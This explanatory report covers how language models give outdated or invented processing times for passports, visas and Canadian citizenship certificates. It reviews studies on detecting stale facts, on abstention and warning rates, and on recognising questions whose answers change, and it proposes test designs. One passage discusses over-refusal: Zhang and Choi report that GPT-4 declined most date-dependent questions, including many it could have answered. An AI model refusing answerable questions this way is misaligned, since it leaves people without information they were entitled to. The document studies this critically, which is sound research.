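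| Stale recall | Yes | A holder who had left before the cutoff | Tuchel as Paris Saint-Germain coach in 2026 (Luis Enrique) | 454 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (Shapiro) | 396 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Someone who never held the post | Bilić as NK Lokomotiva coach in 2026 (Jelavić) | 2,139 |

Of the 850 outdated names, 454 (just over half) belonged to people who had left the post before the model's cutoff. A user who assumed that these answers were right at the cutoff would have underestimated their age. Invented names were even more common, making up 72% of the answers in the three "changed" states.

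The researchers then trained a *probe* to separate facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that had not. A probe is a simple classifier whose input is a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. A question about 2026 is more likely to involve a changed fact than one about 2012, so a probe could do well from the year alone. To prevent this, the researchers used only questions about years after the cutoff in the main test.

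The results are given as *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model. Methods that rely on uncertainty, or on signs that an answer is true or false, averaged only 0.49 to 0.57.

A model can give an old answer confidently, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to whether the answer is current. One measure of uncertainty, *entropy*, is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next words. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulation. A threshold set to catch uncertain answers missed 55% of the stale ones. Asking the same question ten times and comparing the replies worked no better, because a model can repeat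 the same outdated name each time. Getting "10 to 13 weeks" ten times in a row is therefore not evidence that the figure is current.

Elbadry and colleagues also gave pairs of models identical questions about posts whose holder had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The probe's score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff in at least 97.5% of comparisons, so the probe is unlikely to be responding only to the question's wording or the organisation's fame.

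It is less clear what the probe responds to. A model cannot have learned about a change that happened after its training text ended. When the researchers strengthened the signal, probability shifted between different holders of the post, so they concluded that the signal reflects competition between possible answers. Removing it from Llama 2 changed none of 300 answers, so the signal apparently has little effect on what the model answers.

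The probe does not show whether the newer answer is also stored. Hossain and colleagues trained a different probe to find conflicts between a stored old name and a stored new one, which reached an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.66. Both methods need access to a model's internal activations, so neither can help someone checking a reply in ChatGPT.

### From names to waiting times

All six models in Elbadry's study were small, with 2 to 9 billion weights, and their training text was at least two and a half years old by late 2026. They also often gave wrong answers about facts that had not changed. About 59% of all their answers fell into a further group, mainly wrong names for unchanged facts, which the researchers used only to train the probes. Larger models would probably name more office-holders correctly and invent fewer names. The 72% share of invented answers is therefore a poor estimate of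 how often a current model would invent a passport processing time.

The balance between old and invented answers could also differ because passport times are widely copied. Thousands of sites may repeat the US processing time, while few name the coach of a small football club. This repetition should help a model learn a real passport time, but it should also help outdated times persist.

Durations also differ from names in other ways. An official time can return after being replaced, as 6–8 weeks did in December 2023, while a coach who leaves usually doesn't come back. A model can also take the 8 from one range and the 13 from another and answer "8 to 13 weeks", which matches neither. It is less likely to combine the names of two coaches in this way. Visa waits also change more often, sometimes after only a month, while most people hold a post for years. In Dhingra's experiment, a model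 trained without dates did worse than one trained on a single year's text on facts that lasted less than five years, which suggests that visa waits should be especially difficult.

The probe may transfer less well to waiting times than the rest. If it detects competition between possible answers, almost every waiting time could trigger it, because almost all have had several values. The expedited passport time changed and then returned to 2–3 weeks, so the probe might flag that answer even though it is correct. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with official waiting times.

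The general mechanism has better support. Undated text and the mixing of old and new versions can affect numbers as well as names. Together with the old answers from all six models, this makes outdated waiting times likely when a model answers from memory, but the evidence does not measure how often they occur.

### Matching an answer to the dated record

A tester can estimate the effective cutoff for one waiting time without access to the model's internals. The tester turns web search off and asks the question in several new conversations, leaving out the year. The tester then looks up each figure the model gives in the dated record and notes every period in which it was official.

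Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a model gives 10 to 13 weeks for a routine US passport and 7 to 9 weeks for expedited service. In the record, those times match only the period from March to 1 October 2023. They are at least three years and two months out of date, and the routine time is 6 to 7 weeks too long. The match is provisional until the tester has checked archived pages from the pandemic years.

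Adding a date to the question can show whether the model also has a newer figure. If it answers 10 to 13 weeks when the question has no date, but 4 to 6 weeks when asked about June 2026, the newer figure was probably in its training text. The date must fall before the model's cutoff and within the period when the newer figure was official. The model may have the newer figure even if its answer doesn't change, since adding a date did not always work in Hossain's tests.

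Suppose the model answers "6 to 8 weeks", which was the official time in both December 2019 and December 2023. Asking about expedited service doesn't show which date the answer comes from, because the official expedited time was also the same on both dates. If the model also gives 10 to 13 weeks when asked about July 2023, it has evidently learned passport times from that year, which makes December 2023 more plausible. But it could still have learned "6 to 8 weeks" from a page written in 2019.

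The tester should record both years, because choosing one over the other would change the estimated effective cutoff by four years. An applicant does not need to know which year is right, because the answer is two weeks too long on 5 December 2026 in either case.

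## Telling outdated figures from invented ones and from answers about a different wait

An assistant that gives the wrong waiting time may be repeating an old official figure, making one up, or giving a current figure for a different visa, office or stage. A model can sound equally sure in each case, so the tone of an answer doesn't show which error it made. A checker has to compare the number with official figures and with the exact question.

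The Canadian citizenship certificate is a good document to practise on because its official time changed almost every month in 2026. The certificate proves that someone is already a citizen, for example through a Canadian grandparent. It differs from a citizenship grant, which makes a permanent resident a citizen, as New Canadian Media's *Proof-of-citizenship wait jumps to 19 months as queue nears 100,000* explains.

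### A dated record for the citizenship certificate

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) updates its forecast for certificates monthly. The 2025 figures below come from two news sites that copied IRCC's table, CIC News (*IRCC’s updated processing times*, 2025) and Immigration News Canada (2025). *Processing times for proof of Canadian citizenship applications jumps in September* (Moosapeta, 2026) lists the figures from December 2025 to September 2026, and *Americans face major delays in claiming Canadian citizenship* (Percival, 2026) gives the figure for November.

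| Reading | Certificate processing time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 | 5 months | CIC News |
| 1 October 2025 | 7 months | CIC News |
| 9 October 2025 | 8 months | Immigration News Canada |
| 6 November 2025 | 9 months | Immigration News Canada |
| December 2025 | 9 months | Moosapeta |
| January 2026 | 10 months | Moosapeta |
| February 2026 | 11 months | Moosapeta |
| March and April 2026 | 10 months | Moosapeta |
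| May 2026 | 12 months | Moosapeta |
| June 2026 | 15 months | Moosapeta |
| July 2026 | 19 months | Moosapeta |
| August 2026 | 25 months | Moosapeta |
| September 2026 | 33 months | Moosapeta |
| November 2026 | 35 months | Percival |

On 15 December 2025 Canada stopped limiting citizenship by descent to the first generation born abroad, for people born before that date. The number of people waiting for a certificate rose from about 40,400 that month to 139,200 in November 2026. According to Moosapeta, IRCC also stopped finalising descent cases for about a month while it reviewed certificates it had already issued.

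Figures from before 2025 need more care because Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) had two official measures. In February 2023, its public tool showed 14 months, the time within which IRCC had finished 80% of past applications, according to Immigration News Canada (2023). A briefing binder for the immigration minister, IRCC (2025), gives a wait of 4 months for new applicants in the first quarter of 2023. The public tool did not switch to forecasts for certificates until May 2024, according to an IRCC announcement at the time. An assistant that says "14 months" may be repeating a real figure that is missing from a record starting in 2025.

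### A procedure for classifying an answer

1. Write down what the question asks about: the document, the office, the service level, the date of application and the part of the wait. The date of application is easy to forget. Since October 2025, IRCC's tool has given people who have already applied an estimate adjusted to when they did so, according to Minks (2025), in *Permanent residence and citizenship applicants can now look up personalized processing times*. "How long will my application take?" and "How long does an application take?" can therefore have different correct answers.

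2. Compare the answer with the official figure in force that day. "35 months" for a new certificate application in late November 2026 is **correct**.

3. If the number matches, check which period the answer says it covers. Suppose that in September 2026 an assistant tells someone in France, "You'll have your certificate in 33 months." That is a **processing time offered as total time**. IRCC tells people who live outside Canada and the US, and who apply through a Canadian embassy, high commission or consulate, to add 3 to 4 months for mailing, according to Business Today's *Canadian citizenship certificate wait jumps to 33 months from 12 months* (2026). The total is 36 to 37 months.

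4. If the number and the period both match, find out where the assistant got the figure. CIC News' *Processing times rise for permanent residence and citizenship applicants* shows 12 months for a citizenship grant on both 10 August and 3 September 2026. An assistant that repeats the August figure after the September update is right only because the time didn't change. Its answer is **old but still correct**.

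5. If the number doesn't match, look at the current official figures for related services. "2 to 3 weeks" for a routine US passport in December 2026 is **correct for another service level**, since it is the expedited time. The same check finds answers that belong to another consulate or visa category.

6. Then look for the number earlier in the same series. "19 months" for a certificate in November 2026 is **outdated**. It was the July figure, and it is 16 months too short.

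7. If nothing matches, search archived pages and other official measures before calling the figure **invented**. "29 months" for a certificate is a likely case, because the forecast went straight from 25 months to 33.

With only the authority's current page and a careful reading of the question, a checker can identify a correct answer, a figure for another service, or a processing time given as the total time. For the other verdicts, the checker needs the dated record. To identify an answer as old but still correct, the checker must also know whether the assistant searched the web and, if it didn't, when its training text ended.

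A correct answer that is old is as useful to an applicant as a new one, but a tester who counts it as evidence of current knowledge would overestimate how well informed the model is.

One answer can have two faults. If a model told the applicant in France in November 2026, "You'll have your certificate in 19 months," the figure would be outdated and the answer would leave out mailing time. A tester should record both faults, because replacing 19 with 35 would fix only the outdated figure.

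### When a number fits several labels

Suppose that in September 2026 an assistant answered "12 months" to a question about certificates. That was the official certificate time in May, so the answer could be outdated. It was also the current time for a citizenship grant, so the answer could be for the wrong document. IRCC told New Canadian Media that it aims to process 80% of complete certificate applications within 12 months, so the answer could also be a target.

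The checker can narrow this down by asking for the grant and certificate times separately, in a new conversation. If the assistant then gives 12 months for the grant and 33 for the certificate, it probably mixed up the documents the first time. If it gives 12 for both, the ambiguity remains and the checker should record every label that fits.

A match with an old figure may also be a coincidence. Between them, the minister's binder and the monthly readings contain every whole number from 3 to 12 months, so any such figure that a model invented would look outdated. The label "outdated" therefore describes the number and doesn't prove that the model learned it from an old page. Several related figures that match the same month are better evidence of that, as are unusual ranges such as 10 to 13 weeks for a US passport.

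The opposite problem is a number that looks old but has no confirmed date. In *We asked AI 10 immigration questions* (Rodrigues, Minks and Shank, 2025), CIC News asked ChatGPT-4o for the current processing time of Canada's Start-Up Visa, a route to permanent residence for entrepreneurs. ChatGPT-4o answered about 53 months, while IRCC's tool showed more than 10 years. The article calls the answer out of date but doesn't say when 53 months was the official figure.

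The 53-month figure could well have been official at some point. In August 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada reported 37 months, based on the previous six months' cases. The reported figure later rose to over 10 years and may have been 53 months along the way. Until someone finds a published figure of 53 months, "no match yet" is a more accurate label than "outdated" or "invented". ChatGPT-4o may not have answered from memory, since other replies in the same test mentioned events of March and July 2025, long after its training text ended.

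### A test that produced "about 8 months"

On 29 July 2026, a writer for CIC News asked ChatGPT how long a proof-of-citizenship application takes. ChatGPT answered that a routine application currently took about 8 months and suggested checking IRCC's page for the latest estimate. Rodrigues (2026) reports in *We asked a chatbot five questions about Canadian citizenship by descent* that the model was GPT-5.5, the default in the free version at the time, and that web browsing was off.

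The official time that day was 19 months, so the answer was 11 months too short. New Canadian Media confirms the 19-month figure from IRCC's update of 7 July. The next reading, in August, was 25 months. By late November, the same answer would have been 27 months too short.

The 8-month figure also matches an official one. IRCC's tool showed 8 months on 9 October 2025 and had changed to 9 months by 6 November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 December 2025 for the version sold to developers, so the October figure could have been in the training text, though the free ChatGPT version may have had a different cutoff. If the figure did come from the training text, the assistant repeated a time that had been out of date for nearly nine months.

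The minister's binder also gives 8 months, for the third quarter of 2023. The October 2025 figure is the more likely source, because the public tool was not yet showing forecasts for certificates in 2023 and few web pages would have included the 2023 figure. The model could also have guessed, since 8 is the middle of the 4 to 12 months that Cassandra Fultz, an immigration consultant quoted by New Canadian Media, gave as the normal time before the law changed.

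The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that the answer was probably outdated. Asking how long a citizenship grant takes could have strengthened the evidence, because that time was 13 months in October 2025. Repeating the question could also have helped, since the article reports one answer and warns that another user might get a different one.

*We Tested AI (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok) on Canadian Citizenship (2026)* (2026), published by the immigration consultancy Liberty Immigration, describes a very similar test. It also reports an answer of "about 8 months" when the actual figure was 19, and says most of the models it tried gave that answer. It doesn't give the test date, the model versions or each assistant's answer. It advises readers to turn on web browsing but doesn't make clear whether its tests used it.

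The consultancy's five questions are almost word for word those of CIC News, and it reports the same faults in the answers, so its test should not count as a second, independent one. It would also be surprising if models from four companies, trained on different text, had all given the same number for a processing time that kept changing. Both publishers gain from readers' doubts about chatbots, because the consultancy sells reviews of citizenship applications and the CIC News article advertises consultations with an immigration law firm. The official figures confirm that the answer CIC News printed was wrong, whatever the motive for printing it, but they can't be used to check whether the other assistants gave the same answer.

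Liberty Immigration describes the fault as "hallucinating outdated wait times", which confuses inventing a figure with repeating an old one. If the model learned its figure of 8 months from an October page, the figure was real but out of date. Training the model to invent fewer facts would not necessarily remove that error.

### How often models applied superseded law

A single answer can't show how common the fault is. The closest larger test, *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), uses questions about German law whose correct answers depend on which version of a statute applies. An AI model generated 697 question-and-answer pairs from six statutes, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them.

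Of these, 115 depend on an amendment made after the tested models' training cutoffs. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to a landlord's notice to leave. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be written and signed, but from 1 January 2025 an email was enough. A model trained only on the older rule will answer that the objection is invalid.

The researchers put these questions to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Another model graded the answers on several criteria, including the conclusion and whether the answer applied the right version of the law. A legal expert who scored 192 answers across the whole study mostly agreed with that model's grades. The table gives the share of answers that got full marks.

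| Setting | ChatGPT-5.1: conclusion | ChatGPT-5.1: version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: conclusion | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Date-limited retrieval, by similarity | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |
| Date-limited retrieval, by table of contents | 83% | 73% | 83% | 71% |

ChatGPT-5.1's 14% doesn't measure how often the model gave the superseded rule, because an answer could also lose marks by citing the wrong provision or by being only partly right. Prior and colleagues write that the models confidently applied superseded provisions in most cases, but they don't publish a count.

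The design of the questions puts a rough upper limit on how many answers faithfully applied the superseded rule. The reviewers rejected any question on which the old and new law led to the same result, so a model that correctly applied the old rule should have reached the wrong conclusion. ChatGPT-5.1 missed full marks for its conclusion on 69 of the 115 questions, so at most about 60% of its answers faithfully applied the old rule. Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed full marks on 87, but 22 of those answers were refusals, which leaves 65, or at most about 57%.

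The refusals are hard to interpret because the instructions required the models to rely solely on the legal texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient. In the memory-only setting there were no texts, so a model that followed them literally would have refused every question, but ChatGPT-5.1 refused none.

#### What limiting retrieval by date did

*Retrieval* here works like a web search limited to a chosen collection of texts. The researchers' system first found the date of the events in the question. It then discarded every version of a provision not in force on that date, and the model identified which statute applied. One variant fetched the provisions worded most like the question, while the other let the model choose from the statute's table of contents.

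The share of answers with full marks for the version was 59 to 66 percentage points higher than for answers from memory, depending on the model and the variant. The two variants did not differ significantly. When the researchers removed the date filter for a subset of questions, accuracy fell substantially, so excluding the wrong versions accounted for much of the gain. Even with the filter, only about half of the answers got full marks for their legal reasoning.

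For the remaining 197 questions, the correct answer depends on an older version of the law, so the error to look for is using a newer one. On those involving a single provision, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 applied the right version from memory 35%, 15% and 12% of the time, respectively. The better date-limited variant raised those rates to 56%, 73% and 48%. A tester who asks a model for the processing time in a past month should therefore also expect some answers to give a later figure.

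#### Why law is an imperfect stand-in

Answering a legal question is harder than looking up a waiting time because the model must find the provision, know its current wording and apply it to a set of facts. A failure at any stage lowers its score. The memory-only results therefore can't be used to estimate how often the same models would give an outdated passport time.

The researchers also kept only questions where the change in the law mattered. A fair test of waiting times would include old answers that are still correct, which would lower the share of errors. But guessing works better on legal questions, because many have a yes-or-no answer, while a certificate time could be 8, 19 or 35 months.

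The models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may have learned the 2025 amendments in training. They would still lack later changes, and waiting times change more often than statutes, which may stand for years. The forecast for certificates changed every month from May to September 2026.

The result for date-limited retrieval probably carries over best to waiting times, because it depends on removing old versions before the model sees them. But the method needs a collection in which every version has a start and end date. The researchers took theirs from a private website that tracks German federal law. For most waiting times, someone would have to build such a collection first.

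### Travellers with the wrong entry documents

News reports about chatbots and failed trips often concern entry requirements rather than processing times. Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, missed a conference after ChatGPT wrongly told him he didn't need a visa for Chile, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport*, an AI-written summary in its incident monitor. The Spanish influencer Mery Caldass had a similar problem with a trip to Puerto Rico.

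Both cases were about whether a traveller needed permission to enter, not how long that permission takes to get. They show that acting on a wrong answer about travel documents can have serious consequences, but they aren't evidence of outdated processing times, and neither answer has been shown to be outdated. ChatGPT may have repeated an old rule, invented one, or given the rule for another nationality or type of document. To tell these apart, a checker would need the exact question and answer and a dated record of the entry rules for that traveller's passport.

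## Measuring how often models warn that a time may have changed

No published study appears to measure how often language models warn that a passport, visa or permit processing time may be out of date. The closest studies have measured how often models decline to answer questions about government services, or tested whether they recognise questions whose answers change. This evidence is indirect, so anyone who needs a warning rate for processing times will have to measure it.

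Elbadry and colleagues found that models' outdated answers are worded as confidently as their correct ones, so readers depend on the warning. Pęzik and colleagues describe a model whose health advice used outdated, less protective thresholds with no indication that they might not be current.

### A scale for warnings

A *warning* is a statement in an answer that the stated time may have changed since the model learned it. Some warnings help a reader much more than others, so a tester needs to record more than whether an answer contains one. The sample replies below all answer the question "How long does a routine US passport take?"

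| Level | What the reply contains | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No warning | "Routine service takes 6 to 8 weeks." |
| 1 | A general disclaimer | "Routine service takes 6 to 8 weeks. I can make mistakes, so check important information." |
| 2 | A warning about this figure | "Routine service takes 6 to 8 weeks, but that may have changed since my training." |
| 3 | A warning with the figure's date and the official page | "Routine service took 6 to 8 weeks in December 2023 and may have changed. The State Department's processing times page has the current figure." |
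| 4 | Abstention | "I can't give you a reliable current time. Please check the State Department's processing times page." |

When CIC News asked ChatGPT how long a citizenship certificate takes, it answered "about 8 months". This reply belongs at level 2 because it suggested checking the official page but gave no date for the figure. The estimate was also 11 months too short, so a tester should score the warning and the accuracy separately.

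Some replies fall between levels. "I can't say for certain, but it's usually 6 to 8 weeks" still gives the reader a number to plan with, so it is level 2, not an abstention. A reply with a date but no official page, or a page but no date, is also level 2, with a note of which part is missing. "Times vary from office to office" is level 0 because it describes differences between applicants and doesn't suggest that the figure is old. A standing notice that a product shows beneath every chat doesn't count as part of the reply, because otherwise every reply would score at least level 1.

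The date in a level 3 reply needs to be checked against the dated record, because a model can put a current date on an old figure. For example, it might answer "6 to 8 weeks as of December 2026" when the figure is from 2023. This is worse than giving no warning, because it gives the reader a reason not to check the figure.

### How often models abstained on UK government questions

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. They asked 11 models questions from this set, CitizenQuery-UK, and compared the replies with the expected answers.

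Without example answers, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% for Qwen3-32B to 1.37% for Kimi-K2-Instruct, which abstained on about 100 of 7,355 questions. The four ChatGPT models answered a smaller sample of 500 questions, so ChatGPT 5.2's rate of 0.2% represents a single reply. When the researchers showed the models three example answers first, most of the rates rose slightly, but none exceeded 1.58%.

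The models rarely abstained, although their answers were not always accurate and complete. Majithia and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 1, combining the share of its claims that the expected answer supported with how much of that answer it covered. The models' averages ranged from about 0.75 to 0.87, and some replies scored far lower. Kimi-K2-Instruct had the lowest average and the highest abstention rate, which may mean that it declined some questions it would have got wrong.

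Most of the abstention rates are too low to distinguish from measurement error. A small classifier labelled the abstentions, and a manual check found that it mislabelled about 0.67% of valid answers. Only Kimi's abstention rate was significantly higher than that. The classifier could also have missed abstentions, since it counted one only when its confidence was at least 92.5%.

#### Why this is not a warning rate

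The researchers counted replies with disclaimers as ordinary answers because they consider disclaimers good practice. A model could therefore have added "check important information" to every reply and still scored 0%.

More specific warnings are harder to classify. One of the classifier's categories was for replies that acknowledged possible errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge, and the researchers counted those as abstentions. "It was 6 to 8 weeks as of my last update, which may be out of date" fits both that category and the one for disclaimers. Level 1 replies counted as answers and level 4 replies as abstentions, but replies at levels 2 and 3 could have counted as either. The paper doesn't give a separate count for each category. Specific warnings were extremely rare if the classifier put them all among the abstentions, but if it put them among the disclaimers, the results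 don't show how common they were.

The prompt may also have discouraged warnings. The version printed in the paper asks for a concise, factual reply based on UK government advice. It doesn't give the model the current date or ask it to mention that information could be out of date.

The questions cover all 16 subject areas on the gov.uk home page and include immigration, but the paper doesn't report how many are about passport or visa times. According to at least one expected answer, an employer seeking help from the tax authority will typically get the money within 3 weeks, but it can take "up to 10 days" with bank details. That answer is muddled. It is also undated, so if the official time changes, a model that gives the new one will lose marks. Majithia and colleagues recognise this problem and plan regular updates.

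The Open Data Institute, where several of the researchers work, says it is releasing the dataset and code. A tester could then put any passport and visa questions in the dataset to a current model and check how often the replies warn that a processing time may have changed.

### GPT-4 and the 86% figure

An older experiment found almost the opposite. Zhang and Choi (2023) report in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* that GPT-4 declined to answer 86% of the questions they asked it whose answers depend on the date, such as who holds a sports record.

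They counted any reply that mentioned the model's knowledge cutoff or real-time information as abstaining. In one of their examples, ChatGPT names Joe Biden as US president as of September 2021, adds that there may have been an election since, and recommends checking official websites or the news. On the scale above, that reply is a warning, not an abstention. The 86% therefore mixes levels 2, 3 and 4, which makes it the closest thing to a published warning rate for changeable facts.

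| | Zhang and Choi | Majithia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Answers depend on the date | Government services in general |
| Dates in the printed prompt | Training cutoff and current date | None |
| An answer that also mentions the cutoff | Abstention | Ordinary answer or abstention |
| Result | 86% | 0% to 1.37% |

The difference in results between the two tests isn't evidence that models became less cautious, though they may have. Zhang and Choi chose questions that called for a warning, gave the model the two dates needed to infer that its knowledge was old, and counted warnings that the later study could have classified as ordinary answers. Both prompts asked for concise replies, so brevity doesn't explain the gap.

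Zhang and Choi concluded that GPT-4 abstained too often. It abstained on 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and on 79% of those whose answers had not. The 79% figure is weaker evidence of excessive caution than it looks, because the prompt gave GPT-4 a cutoff of September 2021 and a current date of May 2023. The model was therefore warning about changes in the 20 months after its cutoff, when answers that had stayed the same from 2018 to 2021 may have changed.

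A more general problem with judging warnings this way is that a model answering from memory can't detect whether a particular visa wait changed last month, even if it has learned that such waits change often. Suppose that 80 of 200 replies give an outdated time and 120 give the correct one, and that the model warns in 50 of the outdated replies and 70 of the correct ones. The rates, 63% and 58%, are almost the same. That would be a poor result if the warnings were supposed to identify outdated figures, but a model without web search can't do that. It is fairer to compare how often the model warns about changeable facts with how often it warns about facts that never change.

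#### Predicting how long a fact will last

Zhang and Choi's own proposal was to estimate how long a fact stays true and reduce the system's confidence accordingly:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × probability that the fact lasts at least as long as the time since training

Suppose a system is 80% confident in the visa wait time it gives, and its training text ended six months ago. If a wait time has a 20% chance of staying the same for six months, the adjusted confidence is 16% (80% × 20%), and the system could warn that the time may have changed or decline to answer. If the system were also 80% confident about the chemical symbol for gold, its confidence would stay at 80% because the symbol will not change.

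In tests on two older question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018 and questioned about 2021, the method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.265 to 0.131 for one system and from 0.433 to 0.235 for the other. It lowers a system's confidence in old facts but doesn't supply newer ones.

Two features limit its use for waiting times. It counts from the end of training regardless of when the fact began, so a visa wait published five weeks before the cutoff gets the same adjustment as one published on the cutoff date. Its predictions are also very coarse. In the best result Zhang and Choi report, their models estimated the duration of 65% of facts to within three years, while Canada's forecast for citizenship certificates changed every month in mid-2026. A dated record of earlier figures gives a much better estimate because it shows how long each one lasted.

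### Recognising a changeable question when asked

A model must be able to identify which answers change if it is to warn only where it should. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested this with EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages, most of them from real users of a chat assistant. Trained linguists labelled each question *evergreen* if its answer stays the same or *mutable* if it changes.

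The researchers showed 12 models ten labelled examples and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each test question. They scored the verdicts with a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Random guessing scored 0.637.

| Model | Average score over seven languages |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
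| Phi-3 medium (128k version) | 0.366 |

The best general models did clearly better than chance, but a small classifier that Pletenev and colleagues trained for the task scored higher, at 0.906. Size alone didn't determine the scores, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored only 0.791. All these models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

Processing times should be among the easier cases for the classifier, because a question like "How long does a passport take at the moment?" makes it fairly clear that the answer changes. Many of the classifier's mistakes involved superlatives such as "biggest" or "most popular", where the wording doesn't show whether the answer can change.

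Even a model that passes this test every time could tell a user "6 to 8 weeks" without warning that the time may have changed. The researchers asked the models outright whether an answer changes and showed them how to reply. An ordinary user asks only how long a passport takes, so the model has to mention possible changes unprompted, perhaps while also explaining forms and fees.

To compare how often a model identifies an answer as changeable with how often it warns users, a tester can ask it each question in one conversation and, in another, ask whether the answer to that question changes over time. Suppose the model identifies 95% of waiting-time questions as having changeable answers but warns in only 40% of its answers to them. The main problem is then its behaviour, which a change to its instructions might fix. If it identifies only 50%, it also can't reliably tell which answers need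 a warning.

#### How soon the answer will change

A yes-or-no label for whether an answer changes over time puts the name of a president and a visa wait in the same group. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) uses 12 classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. It also marks whether the rate of change depends on circumstances. The US inflation rate, for example, may need checking more often when the economy is unstable.

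Waiting times belong in that group. A fixed rule for routine US passports, such as "this figure is reliable for half a year", would have worked in the summer of 2023 but failed in the autumn.

Without examples, six open models chose exactly the right class for how quickly an answer changes on 29% to 40% of the 4,031 questions, and came within one class on 60% to 76%. The "right" class is itself uncertain, because it was the most common reply from another model asked 13 times. People who labelled a sample of 240 questions matched it 76% of the time. A model could therefore probably tell a reader that a visa wait changes within months rather than decades, but it would need a dated record to support a claim such as "this figure changes every five weeks".

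#### Uncertainty and the decision to search

Pletenev and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's uncertainty and whether the answer to a question changes over time. They tested 11 open models on 400 questions, half of them evergreen (with answers that don't change), using two measures of uncertainty. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.35, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even a correlation of 0.35 means that uncertainty accounts for only about 12% of the variation in changeability. A product that added warnings only when its model was uncertain would therefore give many waiting times without one.

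They then put the same 400 questions to GPT-4o in its web interface and noted when it searched. Whether the answer could change over time predicted searching far better than the uncertainty measures did. Searching had a correlation of at least 0.66 with both the linguists' labels and the trained classifier's predictions, but no more than 0.36 with any uncertainty measure. However, the uncertainty measures apparently came from other models, and GPT-4o's own uncertainty might have predicted its searches better.

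The result still matters for a test of warnings, because a model that identifies an answer as changeable may respond by searching. A reply based on the current official page needs a warning less. With search on, a low warning rate could therefore be good or bad, depending on how often the model searched.

### What developers publish about old information

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users about the training cutoff and warns that a confident reply can be wrong. Its help page advises people to use ChatGPT for a first draft and to verify important information. That advice applies to passport processing times, but only people who read the page will see it, and the page doesn't list the kinds of fact that go out of date quickly.

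*ImmigrationQA* (2026), which trained a small model on US immigration sources, gives a more specific warning: it lists processing times among the facts that official revisions can change, and advises against relying on the model for current fees or form versions. This warning is also in the documentation, where someone reading an answer is unlikely to see it.

Companies can use the system prompt to add warnings to the answer itself. Zhang and Choi's system prompt followed OpenAI's documentation at the time. It gave the knowledge cutoff and the current date but didn't ask for warnings, and GPT-4 still mentioned its limits in most replies. The two dates may have been enough to prompt many of those warnings, but their effect is unknown because there was no second run without them.

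A developer could also ask for level 3 directly, with an instruction such as "When you give a waiting time from memory, state the month it comes from and name the official page." The model may invent the month, however, because waiting times in its training text seldom come with a date. Developers who try this should check the stated months against the dated record before concluding that the instruction helped.

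### Designing a test

The test needs questions that deserve a warning and questions that don't. Otherwise a model that warns in every reply gets a perfect score.

| Type of question | Example | Is a warning about change appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How long does routine US passport service take? | Yes |
| Buried in a plan | I fly to Lisbon on 20 March and have to renew my US passport first. Plan my preparations. | Yes, next to the date for applying |
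| Past date | What was the official time for routine US passport service in July 2023? | No |
| Unchanging | What is the chemical symbol for gold? | No |

The past-date question is the more useful control. It has the same subject and unit as the direct question, but its answer, 10 to 13 weeks, can no longer change. If a model adds "this may have changed" to both answers, the word "passport" is probably triggering the warning. A warning that the model may have the 2023 figure wrong is reasonable, and a tester should record it separately.

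For every direct or buried question, the tester records the test date and saves the official page the same day. The tester asks each question in a new conversation, with any feature that carries over earlier chats switched off, and records the model's version and, if possible, its system prompt. The dates in a prompt may affect how often a model warns, so it helps to run part of the test with and without them.

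#### Waiting times inside a travel plan

A travel plan can depend on a waiting time without mentioning it. If the reply to the Lisbon question says "Send your renewal by 1 February," it allows 47 days for the whole process. A reader who doesn't see that number has less reason to question the timing. Pęzik and colleagues note that even models with search may fail to recognise that a question is time-sensitive when this is only implied.

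The scale applies to plans with one added category. If a plan gives a deadline, the tester works out how much processing time it allows and scores the warning as usual. If it says only "renew your passport early," there is no figure to warn about, so the reply should go in a separate category and be left out of the warning rate. Counting it as a missing warning would unfairly lower the model's rate.

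A warning that "details may change" at the end of a long itinerary is level 1, because it could refer to the flights, the hotels or the weather.

#### Search on and search off

Testing with search off shows how the model presents figures from memory. When search is on, the tester should separate the replies where the model searched from those where it didn't. The most worrying replies are those where the model gives a waiting time without searching or warning that it may have changed, because a user who knows search is available may assume the figure came from the web.

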